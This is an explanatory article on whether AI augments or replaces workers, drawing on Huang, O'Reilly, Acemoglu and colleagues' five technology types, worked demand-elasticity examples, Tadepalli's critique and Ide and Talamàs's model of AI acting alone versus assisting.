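# AI as a Tool That Amplifies People or a Worker That Replaces Them

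## What it means to call AI a tool or a worker

Artificial intelligence (AI) can add to what people do at work, or it can do the work in their place. Engineers, economists, company executives and trade unions disagree about which it does now and which it should do. Part of the disagreement is about whether to call an AI system a tool, like a spreadsheet, or a worker, like the person who fills the spreadsheet in. The rest is about consequences, because the people who design and buy these systems decide which tasks to hand over, and other people's wages depend partly on those decisions. Computer scientists have pursued both aims since the 1960s. The question became much more practical once companies began to sell AI that writes prose and code and can carry out a series of steps without a person at each one.

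### Huang's speech and O'Reilly's reply

On 28 October 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told an audience in Washington that the software industry had so far made only tools, such as Excel and web browsers. "The reason why I know these are tools is because you use them", he said, but "AI is not a tool. AI is work." The transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), published by Investing.com, includes three of his examples. He said that Perplexity's software books holidays by operating a web browser, that the coding assistant Cursor writes code for every software engineer at Nvidia, and that the "AI chauffeur" in a robotaxi uses the car as its tool.

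Huang's point was largely commercial. He put the market for computing tools at about a trillion dollars and the world economy that uses them at a hundred trillion. A company that sells work rather than tools can compete for its customers' payrolls as well as their software budgets. Huang told the audience that AI that "augments labor" would ease a severe labour shortage, and he did not say that people would lose their jobs. He also called Cursor a partner for Nvidia's engineers, but by his own test it is a tool, since the engineers use it. The robotaxi fits his thesis much better, because nobody in the car drives it.

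The technology analyst Ben Thompson recommended the passage to his readers, which prompted a reply from Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of books for programmers. In *Jet Planes for the Mind*, O'Reilly (2025) first argues that complex software has always done work. Amazon's website searches a catalogue of millions of items, calculates tax, takes payment, and sends instructions to robots, warehouse staff and drivers. People used to do much of that. In a 2016 article, O'Reilly himself called such programs "workers" and described the programmers at Google, Amazon and Facebook as their managers. He admits that he can hardly object to the metaphor itself, but he objects to the claim that AI has no precedent, a story that helps to justify the very high valuations of AI companies. He does grant that AI copes better with situations nobody planned for, whereas Amazon's software follows paths that programmers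 laid down in advance.

O'Reilly next argued that AI is a tool because a person is still in charge. Even in programming, where AI was strongest, he wrote that a person starts the work, supervises it and evaluates the result. A correspondent had asked him whether it was not fundamentally different to give an AI coding program a 250-word description and let it read a borrower's files and underwrite the loan. O'Reilly replied that anyone who trusted the AI of the day to do that would be running a very big risk, and that full autonomy was some way off even for code. This judgement was about the systems of November 2025, so it dates faster than the rest of the essay.

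The last argument against calling AI a "worker" is that the word, as O'Reilly wrote, is too often code for "it can replace human employees". Calling AI a worker also overrates it by underrating people, since AI resembles a worker only if a worker is a component that does as it is told. O'Reilly asked for AI to be "a jet plane for the mind", which would give its users more power to act.

### From Licklider to the jet plane

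The idea behind that phrase dates back to the beginnings of interactive computing. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, foresaw a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results. Sixty-five years later, O'Reilly's description of a person who initiates, supervises and evaluates divides the work in nearly the same way. Licklider also saw how the partnership could go wrong. Fox and Shorey (2025), in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, quote his remark about mechanised systems in which "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped".

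Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the partnership into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he sought ways to give "direct aid to an individual" in understanding complex situations and solving problems. In a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". His laboratory later produced the computer mouse and hypertext. Licklider helped fund the laboratory and, as Fox and Shorey point out, also funded John McCarthy's Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Researchers there tried to reproduce human vision and speech in machines and built an early robotic arm. Work on augmenting people and work on imitating them therefore began side by side, with the same funder.

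In the early 1980s Steve Jobs, co-founder of Apple, gave the first of those projects its slogan when he called the computer "a bicycle for our minds". *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'* (Wang, 2026) reports that Jobs, as a boy, had seen a graphic in *Scientific American* showing that a person on a bicycle used less energy to travel than any animal. In "Tech's Two Philosophies", a 2018 piece that O'Reilly quotes, Thompson described both projects as still active. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented computers as saving people time "by doing things for you". Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, said that "the computer enables you to do your work better and more efficiently". Both philosophies described products that people liked and paid for, so preferring one did not imply that the other company was bad.

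O'Reilly replaced the bicycle with a jet plane because a jet goes further and faster. Four months later, Dashun Wang, who studies how science works at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, used almost the same metaphor in the journal *Nature*, but as a warning. AI agents speed people up more than bicycles do, Wang wrote, but "they are harder to control and the consequences of mistakes can be huge". In Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026), he explained that a bicycle crash does mostly local damage, whereas an aeroplane crash can kill everyone on board and hurt people on the ground. He had in mind SciSciGPT, a set of AI agents his team had built that carry out statistical analysis and draw charts much more efficiently than researchers do. He feared that fast science without reflection would converge "on mistakes at scale". His remedy is a "pilot-in-command",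 one researcher who remains responsible for a crew of agents. Wang agrees with O'Reilly that complete automation should not be the central goal. But the aeroplane metaphor makes it clearer than the bicycle does that keeping a person in charge takes training and rules, and that most of the people exposed to the risk are passengers, not pilots.

### The terms, in one trade

An electrician at a small firm finds faults, pulls cable through walls, prices jobs, orders parts and fills in safety certificates. Economists call each of these units of work a task and treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Expertise is the specific know-how that a task requires. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that expertise earns a good wage only when somebody needs it and few people have it. They compare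 school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both keep traffic from colliding, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while learning to be a controller takes years. Among the electrician's tasks, fault-finding is the one that requires scarce expertise.

Now the firm buys some AI. The electrician photographs a fuse board, the software lists likely faults, and the electrician chooses which to test, makes the repair and signs the certificate. The AI is a tool here because a person sets it to work, directs it and judges it, and the output counts as that person's work. If the software also compares prices on suppliers' websites and orders parts, it is an agent, which is AI software that takes a series of actions towards a goal rather than only returning text.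 An agent can still be a tool if the electrician sets the budget and checks the order. It becomes an AI worker when the firm gives it a whole piece of work to finish in place of a person, with little or no human direction. For example, it is an AI worker for quotations if it handles all the pricing and nobody at the firm looks at a quotation before the customer does.

The program can be identical in those two cases. The words "tool" and "worker" describe an arrangement between people and software, and many arrangements fall between the two, such as one in which somebody glances at every tenth quotation. Whether a given product "is" a tool or a worker is therefore probably the wrong question, or at least a premature one.

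Automation means moving a task from a person to a machine, as the firm did with its quotations. Augmentation means using AI to add to what a person can do while they keep doing the work, as with the fuse board. The economists' term "labour-augmenting" is narrower and means more output per hour in tasks that people already do. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an electric cable stripper that replaces a hand stripper, whereas a robot that installs the cable itself is automation. (Their own term, "pro-worker AI", is stricter than either because it requires AI to make human skill and expertise more valuable.) A single purchase can both automate and augment. If software takes over the quotations and the electrician spends the freed hours on difficult faults, the firm has automated one task and may have made the rest of the job more skilled. If the firm instead uses the freed hours to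 employ fewer electricians, the same technology has a quite different outcome for the staff.

The labour share is the part of income, or of value added, that goes to workers, while the rest goes to the owners of capital. If a job brings in $1,000 after the cost of materials and the firm pays $700 of that in wages, the labour share is 70 percent. If software then does the pricing and the wage bill for the same job falls to $600, the share falls to 60 percent, even though nobody's hourly pay has gone down. Acemoglu and colleagues hold that automation always lowers the labour share in the industry where it happens, because machines take over tasks from people.

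### What would make an AI system a worker

O'Reilly gave a draft of his essay to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, asked whether it was a worker or a tool, and printed the output, which lists what a human worker has and Claude lacks. One item is initiative, since Claude acts only when someone prompts it, and even an instruction to work out the best approach comes from outside. Another is continuing purpose, which brings a person who takes up the piano back to it months later because they care about it, while Claude starts each conversation afresh. The output also lists preferences of one's own, like those of an employee who complies with a request but resents it. The most important item, according to the output, is having something at stake, such as a livelihood, relationships with colleagues, or pride in the work.

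The list is weak evidence about the model itself, because the model had just received a draft that argued for the conclusion, and language models produce text to suit what they are given. The output also leaves open whether the model lacks preferences or just can't detect them by introspection. The list is better treated as a set of criteria that O'Reilly endorses, and these criteria differ in kind. Initiative and continuity are partly matters of engineering. The electrician's firm could schedule an agent to look for late deliveries every morning and could store its notes from one day to the next. Philosophers may ask whether that is real initiative, but a purchasing clerk who used to chase the deliveries is more likely to worry about losing that work to the agent.

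Having something at stake affects what others owe the worker. An employer should care whether an employee is flourishing, as the Claude output puts it, but owes no such concern to a tool. It also affects who is to blame. If a tool gives bad advice, the people who built it, deployed it or relied on it are responsible. O'Reilly concedes that his case here rests on present facts, and writes that "the ethical calculus changes entirely" if AI systems acquire genuine volition and a stake in their work.

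The concession is fair, but the whole list addresses a question that Huang did not raise. A robotaxi has no livelihood or resentment, yet it still drives the passenger home. An AI system can fail every one of O'Reilly's tests for being a worker and still replace one. So O'Reilly's case against AI workers has to rest on what happens to people.

O'Reilly ends his essay by asking companies that build or deploy AI to consider whether it lets its users do things that were previously impossible, whether it lets more people do what only highly skilled specialists could do before, and whether the productivity gains go to its users or mainly to those who develop and own it. He answers the first two questions with an unreserved yes. The third, he says, "haunts" him, because in the first industrial revolution several generations passed before the owners of the machines shared the gains widely. The second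 question deserves more worry than he gives it. When AI lets a novice do a specialist's work, the novice gains but the specialist faces new competition, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues do not count such technologies as clearly good for workers.

### Altman's version and its critics

On 1 May 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* adds that he called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term. Later that month, Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, reported that Altman had expected more white-collar jobs to vanish by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

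Altman's emphasis has changed. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) recalls in *AI's big messaging pivot* that Altman warned of "a new idle class" in 2014 and wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, but by 2024 was saying that people would always find things to do. OpenAI's mission is still to create artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is hard to read as a description of a tool. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and on the same page named an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. They want that system to stay steerable and accountable to people, so the two statements do not quite contradict each other,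 but they show that a company can talk about augmenting people while planning extensive automation.

Critics think AI companies use this language to make their plans to automate work sound better. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, quotes Altman's post as an example of companies saying what "sounds better than admitting that they plan to automate almost all work". Fox and Shorey call this practice "augmentation washing", by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting products. Their main example is Amazon. The *New York Times* reported that the company's internal documents avoided the words "automation" and "AI" and preferred "cobot", for collaborative robot, in plans that could let it avoid hiring as many as 600,000 people by 2033. Smith concedes that the new message is good public relations but welcomes it because researchers who keep repeating that AI is a tool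 may start to build it as one.

So O'Reilly can make a demand with the same sentence an AI company uses to reassure people, and readers can't tell from the wording whether it is true.

### Six claims to test

O'Reilly's case contains at least six claims that evidence could support or undermine.

1. The label changes how people act. O'Reilly expects an executive who thinks of AI as a worker to automate what the company already does, and one who thinks of it as a tool to set employees new and harder problems. Experimenters can test this by changing the word and holding the software constant. Some officials already act as if it were true: Fox and Shorey report that the governor's administration in Pennsylvania has ruled out personifying an AI system as a worker or employee.

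2. Tools keep human skill valuable, and replacements cheapen it. If so, pay and employment should hold up where people use AI to extend their expertise and weaken where AI supplies the expertise instead. The trouble is that a very good tool may also make a skill common.

3. People with AI do better than AI alone. Acemoglu and colleagues reason that a machine working by itself must be nearly flawless, while a doctor's stethoscope can be far from perfect and still improve the diagnosis. A proper test has to include the AI working alone. Many comparisons pit people who have AI against people who lack it, and those cannot show whether the person is still adding anything.

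4. AI lacks initiative and judgement. Altman has said something similar about OpenAI's own models, which in his words "don't do kind of the long-term, complex task supervision well at all", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. But he and Pachocki also expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its staff. Of the six claims this one depends most on the date, and only records of what AI now does without people can settle it.

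5. Builders and governments can choose the direction. Acemoglu and colleagues think public policy can steer AI towards helping workers. Smith thinks society cannot dictate the economic value of a technology before it exists, though he leaves room for researchers to change course themselves. If nobody can choose, O'Reilly's advice has no one to act on it.

6. Users, and not only owners, can receive the gains. The writer Cory Doctorow, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, describes what AI companies promise investors: an employer will fire you, keep half of your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Altman, too, has conceded that AI is upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knows what to do about it, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported. This claim can fail even if the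 other five hold. An electrician may find faults twice as fast with AI, and enjoy the work more, while the firm and its software supplier divide the extra income between them.

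## Economic models of tools that help and machines that replace

An electrician's firm that buys AI may end up with more or fewer skilled electricians, and economists build models to predict which. For a long time, most of their models could not address this question because they treated technology as a single force that raised the output of workers and machines together. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu, one of the three economists behind the term "pro-worker AI", calls this "blackboxing of technology" one of the least productive things his profession has done. He admits he did it himself for the first 15 years of his career.

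### The task model

The alternative starts from the tasks a firm must complete to sell a product. The firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Wiring an office, for example, requires planning the work, running cable through the walls, connecting it, testing it and certifying it. New technology can speed up a task without changing who does it, move a task from a person to a machine, or add a task that nobody did before. These changes affect workers quite differently, even if all of them make the office cheaper or better.

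When a machine takes over a task at a firm that wires offices, the firm needs fewer hours of labour per office, which lowers the demand for workers. But wiring also gets cheaper, so customers order more of it, and the firm needs more work done on the tasks that people still do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* stresses this second effect, since businesses automate to make their output cheaper. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

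The model does imply that the labour share falls in the industry that automates. Acemoglu told his interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, that demand for the remaining tasks can keep people in work and may even raise their wages, but never by enough to restore the old share. Workers can still earn more from a smaller share if total income grows enough. Cowen was unconvinced that the labour share falls, and cited research on France up to 2019, by Barany, Patel and Siegel, that found no harm to it. Acemoglu did not know the paper. He answered that the evidence from firms and sectors is very clear, and that national totals are harder to interpret because the mix of firms also changes.

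### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types by what they do to tasks.

| Type | Example | Output per hour | Pay and the value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand stripper | Up | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up | Up or down | About the same |
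| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Up | Expertise loses value; wages can go either way | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter, a clip that reads blood oxygen | Up | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, lighting that senses who is in the room | Up | Up | Up |

Output per hour rises in every row, so productivity alone cannot show whether a technology is good for the people who work with it.

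Capital-augmenting technology makes machines more productive, just as labour-augmenting technology makes workers more productive. The difference hardly matters to an electrician, whose wage depends on prices in both cases. If the price of installing cable falls faster than the amount of installation rises, installers earn less, although each gets more done. The labour share barely moves, because no tasks have shifted between workers and machines.

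An endnote in the paper limits the neutral result to narrow improvements, such as a better cable stripper. A technology that made machines better at every task would shift work towards machines, somewhat as automation does. A new general-purpose language model is rarely better at just one thing, so an upgrade that looks like an improvement to an existing tool may belong closer to the automation row.

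Automation can hurt workers in two ways. The firm needs fewer of them for the task, and the expertise the task required loses its market value. Even if demand for cabling soars once robots install it, nobody will pay electricians to install it, and the displaced installers' cabling skills will be worth little in their next job. If anyone could learn to install cable in a few hours, installers would have no expertise to lose. The harm therefore depends on which task is automated. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed the word processor but resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023. The word processor saved them hours, whereas AI threatens the skill studios pay them for, which is making up stories.

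Automating one trade can also raise the value of work in a related trade, though not always for long. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap during the Industrial Revolution, which created more work for weavers. Factories then mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century.

Expertise-levelling technology lets one group do work that previously required another group's training. Before the pulse oximeter, measuring a patient's blood oxygen took a phlebotomist to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician clips on the device and reads a number. This benefits the medical technician but hurts the other workers unless they can move on to harder work. A doctor, for example, might spend the time saved on complex cases.

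In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects strongly to leaving expertise-levelling technologies off the list of things that are good for workers. He points out that education also levels expertise and that mass schooling destroyed the premium literate people once earned, yet he doesn't recall anyone ever saying that universal education was bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that they call such technologies mixed, which is also true of mass literacy. But the comparison shows that "unambiguously pro-worker" is a poor guide to what a society should want, because teaching everyone to read would not qualify.

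The last type of technology creates new tasks. Ethernet networks, fibre optics and occupancy-sensing lights made the cabling in buildings more extensive and complicated, and electricians had to learn skills that no electrician had needed before. People then do a larger share of all tasks, so the labour share rises. Because the expertise is new, few people have it, and there is no established group for newcomers to undercut. This is why the paper calls only this type unambiguously good for workers. The effect of the augmenting types depends on prices, automation lowers the value of the expertise it replaces, and levelling helps some workers at the expense of others.

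The paper adds that new tasks do not always raise pay. They do so when they need know-how that few people have. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Some of the occupations were new, but the pay was low because the skills they needed were common or quick to learn. By contrast, data scientists, whom American statistical agencies did not recognise as an occupation until 2018, numbered 246,000 by 2024 and had median earnings of $113,000. New tasks also have to keep coming, since according to the paper they are the main reason that two centuries of automation have not pushed the labour share towards zero.

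### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Most technologies combine several of the five types. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical AI products for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They usually train in the military or at an approved school, and must pass federal exams to be certified.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator combines a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors with software that guides the wearer through each inspection and repair. Its selling point is that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the work, so the airline has no reason to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge. Pay falls, even if maintenance becomes so cheap that the airline hires more people to do it.

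A person using the Automator still does the physical work, but the Automator isn't a tool, because the person follows the software's directions, much as Licklider feared. It was designed to make a skilled trade worthless, yet it easily passes O'Reilly's second test because it lets more people do specialists' work.

The Automator would still benefit some workers by opening aircraft maintenance to people who would otherwise take worse-paid jobs, much as Uber and Lyft opened taxi driving to almost any adult with a car and a smartphone. Acemoglu and colleagues count 288,971 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,371 in 2018. That is a rise of 170 percent, although the body of their paper puts it at around 60 percent. Over the same years, drivers' average earnings fell from 67 percent of the economy-wide average to 55 percent. With either figure for the rise in drivers,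 their combined earnings still grew faster than average pay. Acemoglu and colleagues don't classify ride-hailing as pro-worker, but they acknowledge that it was good for the entrants, who now outnumber the old drivers.

The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant is for people who already have some training. A mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the software recommends tests and procedures. It also advises on regulations, completes the paperwork and forecasts when the aircraft will be fit to fly. Trainees can practise on realistic cases, as pilots do in a flight simulator. Mechanics can take on rare and complex faults that they couldn't handle before, which count as new tasks. But junior mechanics can now do work that airlines used to reserve for senior ones, which may hurt the senior mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues go only as far as calling the Assistant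 "much closer to pro-worker AI".

The paper's third product, AMT Liftoff, retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Trainees first practise in a virtual workshop and then get live support on the job. Because hardly anyone does this work yet, the newcomers take nothing from incumbents, so the paper judges Liftoff to be pro-worker without reservation. It admits that such cases are rare, and that today's trainees may one day resent a "Liftoff II" that trains their own competitors even faster. But it seems to miss that Liftoff is good for workers partly because of when it arrives. If a company sold the same software twenty years later, to a spaceflight industry full of experienced technicians, it would be an expertise-levelling technology.

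### What a lower price does to hours of work

The five types give the direction of some effects but not their size. A simple example shows how much depends on customers. Suppose a product's only input is 10 hours of work at $30 an hour, so it costs $300. Tool A makes each hour 1.5 times as productive, so the product takes 6.67 hours and costs $200. Machine B does 4 of the 10 hours of work for $20, and the remaining 6 hours cost $180, so the product also costs $200. Tool A is labour-augmenting and Machine B is automation, but customers can't tell the difference because the price is the same.

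How much more buyers purchase depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is constant, a fall from $300 to $200 multiplies the number of units sold by 1.5 raised to the power of the elasticity. The total hours of work equal the number of units sold times the hours each one takes.

| Price elasticity | Change in units sold | Change in hours with Tool A | Change in hours with Machine B |
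|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% | −27% |
| 1 | +50% | 0 | −10% |
| 1.1 | +56% | +4% | −6% |
| 1.26 | +67% | +11% | 0 |
| 2 | +125% | +50% | +35% |

At every elasticity, Machine B leaves 10 percent fewer hours than Tool A, because 6 is 10 percent less than 6.67. Between elasticities of 1 and 1.26, the type of technology determines whether hours rise or fall. But demand can matter more. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes the effect of Tool A from an 18 percent loss of hours to a 50 percent gain. Machine B also leaves far more work at an elasticity of 2 than Tool A does at 0.5.

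The labour share changes as Acemoglu says it does. Wages make up all of the $200 with Tool A but only $180, or 90 percent, with Machine B, however much customers buy. At an elasticity of 2, Machine B raises the total wage bill by 35 percent even though labour's share of sales falls from 100 percent to 90.

These results assume that the wage stays at $30, that the price always equals the cost, and that Tool A itself is free. A fixed wage suits an occupation that people can easily join or leave, where all the adjustment happens in hours worked. Aircraft mechanics can't change trades so quickly. Suppose instead that the same people keep working the same hours with Tool A. The tool helps each of them make 50 percent more of the product, and the product's price has to fall until customers buy all of it. At an elasticity of 0.5, their pay drops from $30 an hour to $20. At an elasticity of 2, it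 rises to about $36.70.

The assumption about price favors workers. If the firm has few competitors and keeps charging $300, customers buy no more than before. Hours then fall by a third with Tool A and by 40 percent with Machine B, however elastic demand is, and the firm keeps the $100 savings. O'Reilly's worry about who receives the gains therefore applies to employment too, since workers keep their hours only if customers get some of the savings.

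### Tadepalli's objection

On 23 November 2026 Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter *Beyond Imitation*, argued that AI's impact on labour "is a property of the economy, not of AI". He thinks the distinction between automation and augmentation makes sense only if one holds the rest of the economy fixed. Fertiliser, for example, raises a farm's output without taking over any of the farmer's tasks. But people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the extra output reduces the demand for farm labour.

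His other case, taken from an essay by David Oks, is about banking. The cash machine automated part of a bank teller's job, yet it increased the demand for branches and so helped teller employment. The iPhone wasn't designed to imitate a teller, but it reduced the number of tellers by making mobile banking possible. Customers had less need of branches, and banks needed fewer people to staff them.

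Fertiliser behaves like Tool A in the worked example at an elasticity of 0.5, where a technology that automates nothing still cuts hours by 18 percent. It counts against the loose argument, common in company statements and implicit in much of O'Reilly's essay, that workers are safe as long as AI helps them and leaves their tasks alone. It doesn't work as an objection to Acemoglu and colleagues, because they would class fertiliser as an augmenting technology, and they already call the effect of such technologies on workers ambiguous.

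The cash machine also fits the worked example, resembling Machine B in a market where the elasticity is above 1.26, with the bank branch as the product. The iPhone does not fit, because the example assumes that no rival product appears. The iPhone gave customers an alternative to the branch without changing what a branch cost to run. If a rival takes away a tenth of the customers at every price, then at an elasticity of 1.1, the 4 percent gain in hours from Tool A becomes a 6 percent loss. People can therefore lose their work to a technology that never enters their workplace, and no study of their tasks would have predicted it.

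But Tadepalli goes too far when he writes that the iPhone "certainly meets" the definition of a pro-worker technology. The phone gave many people new capabilities, but a banking app lets customers do much of what a teller used to do for them, which looks a lot like automation. He also gives no employment figures. The case shows how hard classification is, since the answer depends on whether one looks at the phone or at the app.

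Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a technology can hurt the workers it directly affects even while labour as a whole gains, because a growing stock of capital raises demand for workers elsewhere. They accept that automation sometimes raises wages, and add that a firm may automate purely to weaken its employees' bargaining position, which increases profit without increasing output. They describe pro-worker AI as "a distinct vision for how to use existing and emerging technologies" rather than a separate technology. Tadepalli acknowledges that they understand the ambiguity but complains that their rhetoric does not reflect it.

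Tadepalli has a point about the definition, which requires a technology both to expand what workers can do and to make their skill more valuable. He argues that expanding what people can do is a feature of the technology, but the value of their skill is not. Gans had already found a related problem. A technology that gives more people a capability also makes that capability less scarce, so meeting the first requirement can keep it from meeting the second.

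Later statements by Johnson and Acemoglu each tend to keep only half of the original definition. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, Simon Johnson describes deploying AI in a way that "increases the demand for human expertise". Nobody can confirm that outcome until employers have changed whom they hire and what they pay. Acemoglu told Cowen that he means AI that lets workers do "new or more sophisticated things", and he mentioned nurses, journalists and electricians. An engineer could build to that specification, but it also covers the AMT Assistant, which leaves some senior mechanics worse off, and perhaps the pulse oximeter. Neither version can identify in advance which technologies raise the value of people's skills, as the original definition was meant to do.

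Tadepalli credits earlier critics, including one at Justified Posteriors, the newsletter and podcast of the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell. They hosted Acemoglu in September 2026 to discuss pro-worker AI. Others also attribute the effects on workers to causes outside the technology, but they disagree about which causes. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up Gans's critique and attributes the effects on jobs to "millions of decisions from businesses and entrepreneurs". On the left, the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on deliberate policy decisions that gave employers too much power over typical workers.

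Acemoglu gave Cowen an example that suggests "the economy" is too vague an answer. When Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers brought in robots, they also redesigned jobs and created many new tasks for people, but American carmakers did not. The difference came from managers' decisions rather than from the robots or demand for cars, which supports O'Reilly's view that employers have a real choice about how to use a machine.

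How far demand and management can outweigh the technology depends on how much of the work the machine does. Machine B took 4 of the 10 hours, and an elasticity of 1.26 was enough to keep total hours steady. If another machine takes 9 hours and costs $170 per product, the product still costs $200, but keeping total hours steady requires an elasticity of about 5.7, which would be extraordinary. If that machine cost only $20, the product would cost $50 and the required elasticity would be about 1.3. Workers therefore lose most from automation that replaces a lot of labour but saves customers little. If a machine takes all 10 hours, no elasticity can restore any of them. Tadepalli's claim that the effect belongs to the economy is thus much more convincing for AI that leaves people a good part of the job than for AI that can do all of it.

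## Economic models and arguments about AI that works alone

AI that can finish a piece of work by itself gives a firm more choices than a tool that needs a skilled worker, such as an electrician's cable stripper. The firm can have the AI advise its junior staff, replace them with it, or put a team of AI agents under its best expert. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models who gains in each case, and what would change if regulation or technical limits kept AI to giving advice.

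### Who gains when AI may act alone

People in this model differ only in the share of problems they can solve without help. Suppose an expert who can solve nine-tenths of problems supervises four people who can each solve half. On an average day, two of the four get stuck and call the expert. If each call takes half a day, the calls fill the expert's time, and the team solves 3.6 problems a day. The same five people working separately would solve 2.9. Firms therefore make the less knowledgeable people "workers", who take on routine problems, and the more knowledgeable people "solvers", who deal with the exceptions.

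Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which firms run on rented computing power, or "compute". All the agents know the same amount. AI that may act alone can be a worker or a solver, or can work without any people. One of their examples is the payments company Klarna, which they say automated more than 700 customer service roles. AI that may only assist can be a solver but can't take on a problem itself. An example is software that suggests replies to customer service staff during a conversation.

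One example in the paper assumes that knowledge is spread evenly across the population and that each call takes half of a solver's day. The table applies the paper's formulas to that example and values each solved problem at $100. The weaker AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and the stronger one 85 percent. Before AI, people who can solve less than about 76 percent of problems are workers, so the weaker AI matches a worker and the stronger AI matches a solver.

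| | Daily pay of someone who can solve nothing alone | Daily pay of someone who can solve everything | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36 | $158 | $69 |
| Weaker AI, may act alone | $27 | $200 | $76 |
| Weaker AI, may only assist | $43 | $156 | $70 |
| Stronger AI, may act alone | $43 | $200 | $71 |
| Stronger AI, may only assist | $85 | $124 | $87 |

The most knowledgeable people do best when AI is allowed to work alone, because they can spend the whole day on problems that an AI agent couldn't solve. They answer two calls a day, each of which adds $100. The least knowledgeable people do best when AI is only allowed to assist, because it gives them answers without competing for their work. They also keep the whole benefit, since idle compute has no other use and its price falls to zero.

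The weaker AI, acting alone, cuts pay at the bottom from $36 to $27 because the best solvers move to supervising AI, and human workers must turn to less knowledgeable people for help. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where researchers found junior analysts growing more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. Anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI also earns less when it may act alone. In this example, that person's pay falls from $58 to $43 with the weaker AI and from $100 to $85 with the stronger one.

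Total output is always higher when AI may act alone, because no compute sits idle. Suppose there are three AI agents for every person. With the stronger AI, output is about $326 per person if it may act alone and $87 if it may only assist. But people earn only $71 of the $326, a labour share of 22 percent, and the rest goes to whoever owns the computers. Ide and Talamàs describe the choice as a trade-off between output and inequality. Going by the averages in the table, people as a group earn more if the weaker AI may act alone, but with the stronger AI they earn more if it may only assist. If everyone owned an equal share of the computers, everyone would be better off letting AI act alone.

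These results depend on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that AI companies charge no more than the competitive price for compute, but a company with few rivals could charge more and take much of the $85 that the least knowledgeable person earns with the stronger assistant. The model also assumes that there is always more work to do. In an extension where compute outgrows the supply of work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable people also lose if AI can solve every problem.

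The model helps explain why two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Several trials have found that AI assistance helps the least skilled workers most, while data on job advertisements suggest that employers want fewer people for entry-level office work. Ide and Talamàs point out that the trials tested AI that could only assist, so the results may not apply to AI that works alone.

### Bargaining power and the Turing Trap

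Pay also depends on how easily an employer can do without a worker. This is central to the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's case against building AI to imitate people. In 1950, the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that the closer machines come to imitating people, the better they substitute for workers and the less workers can demand.

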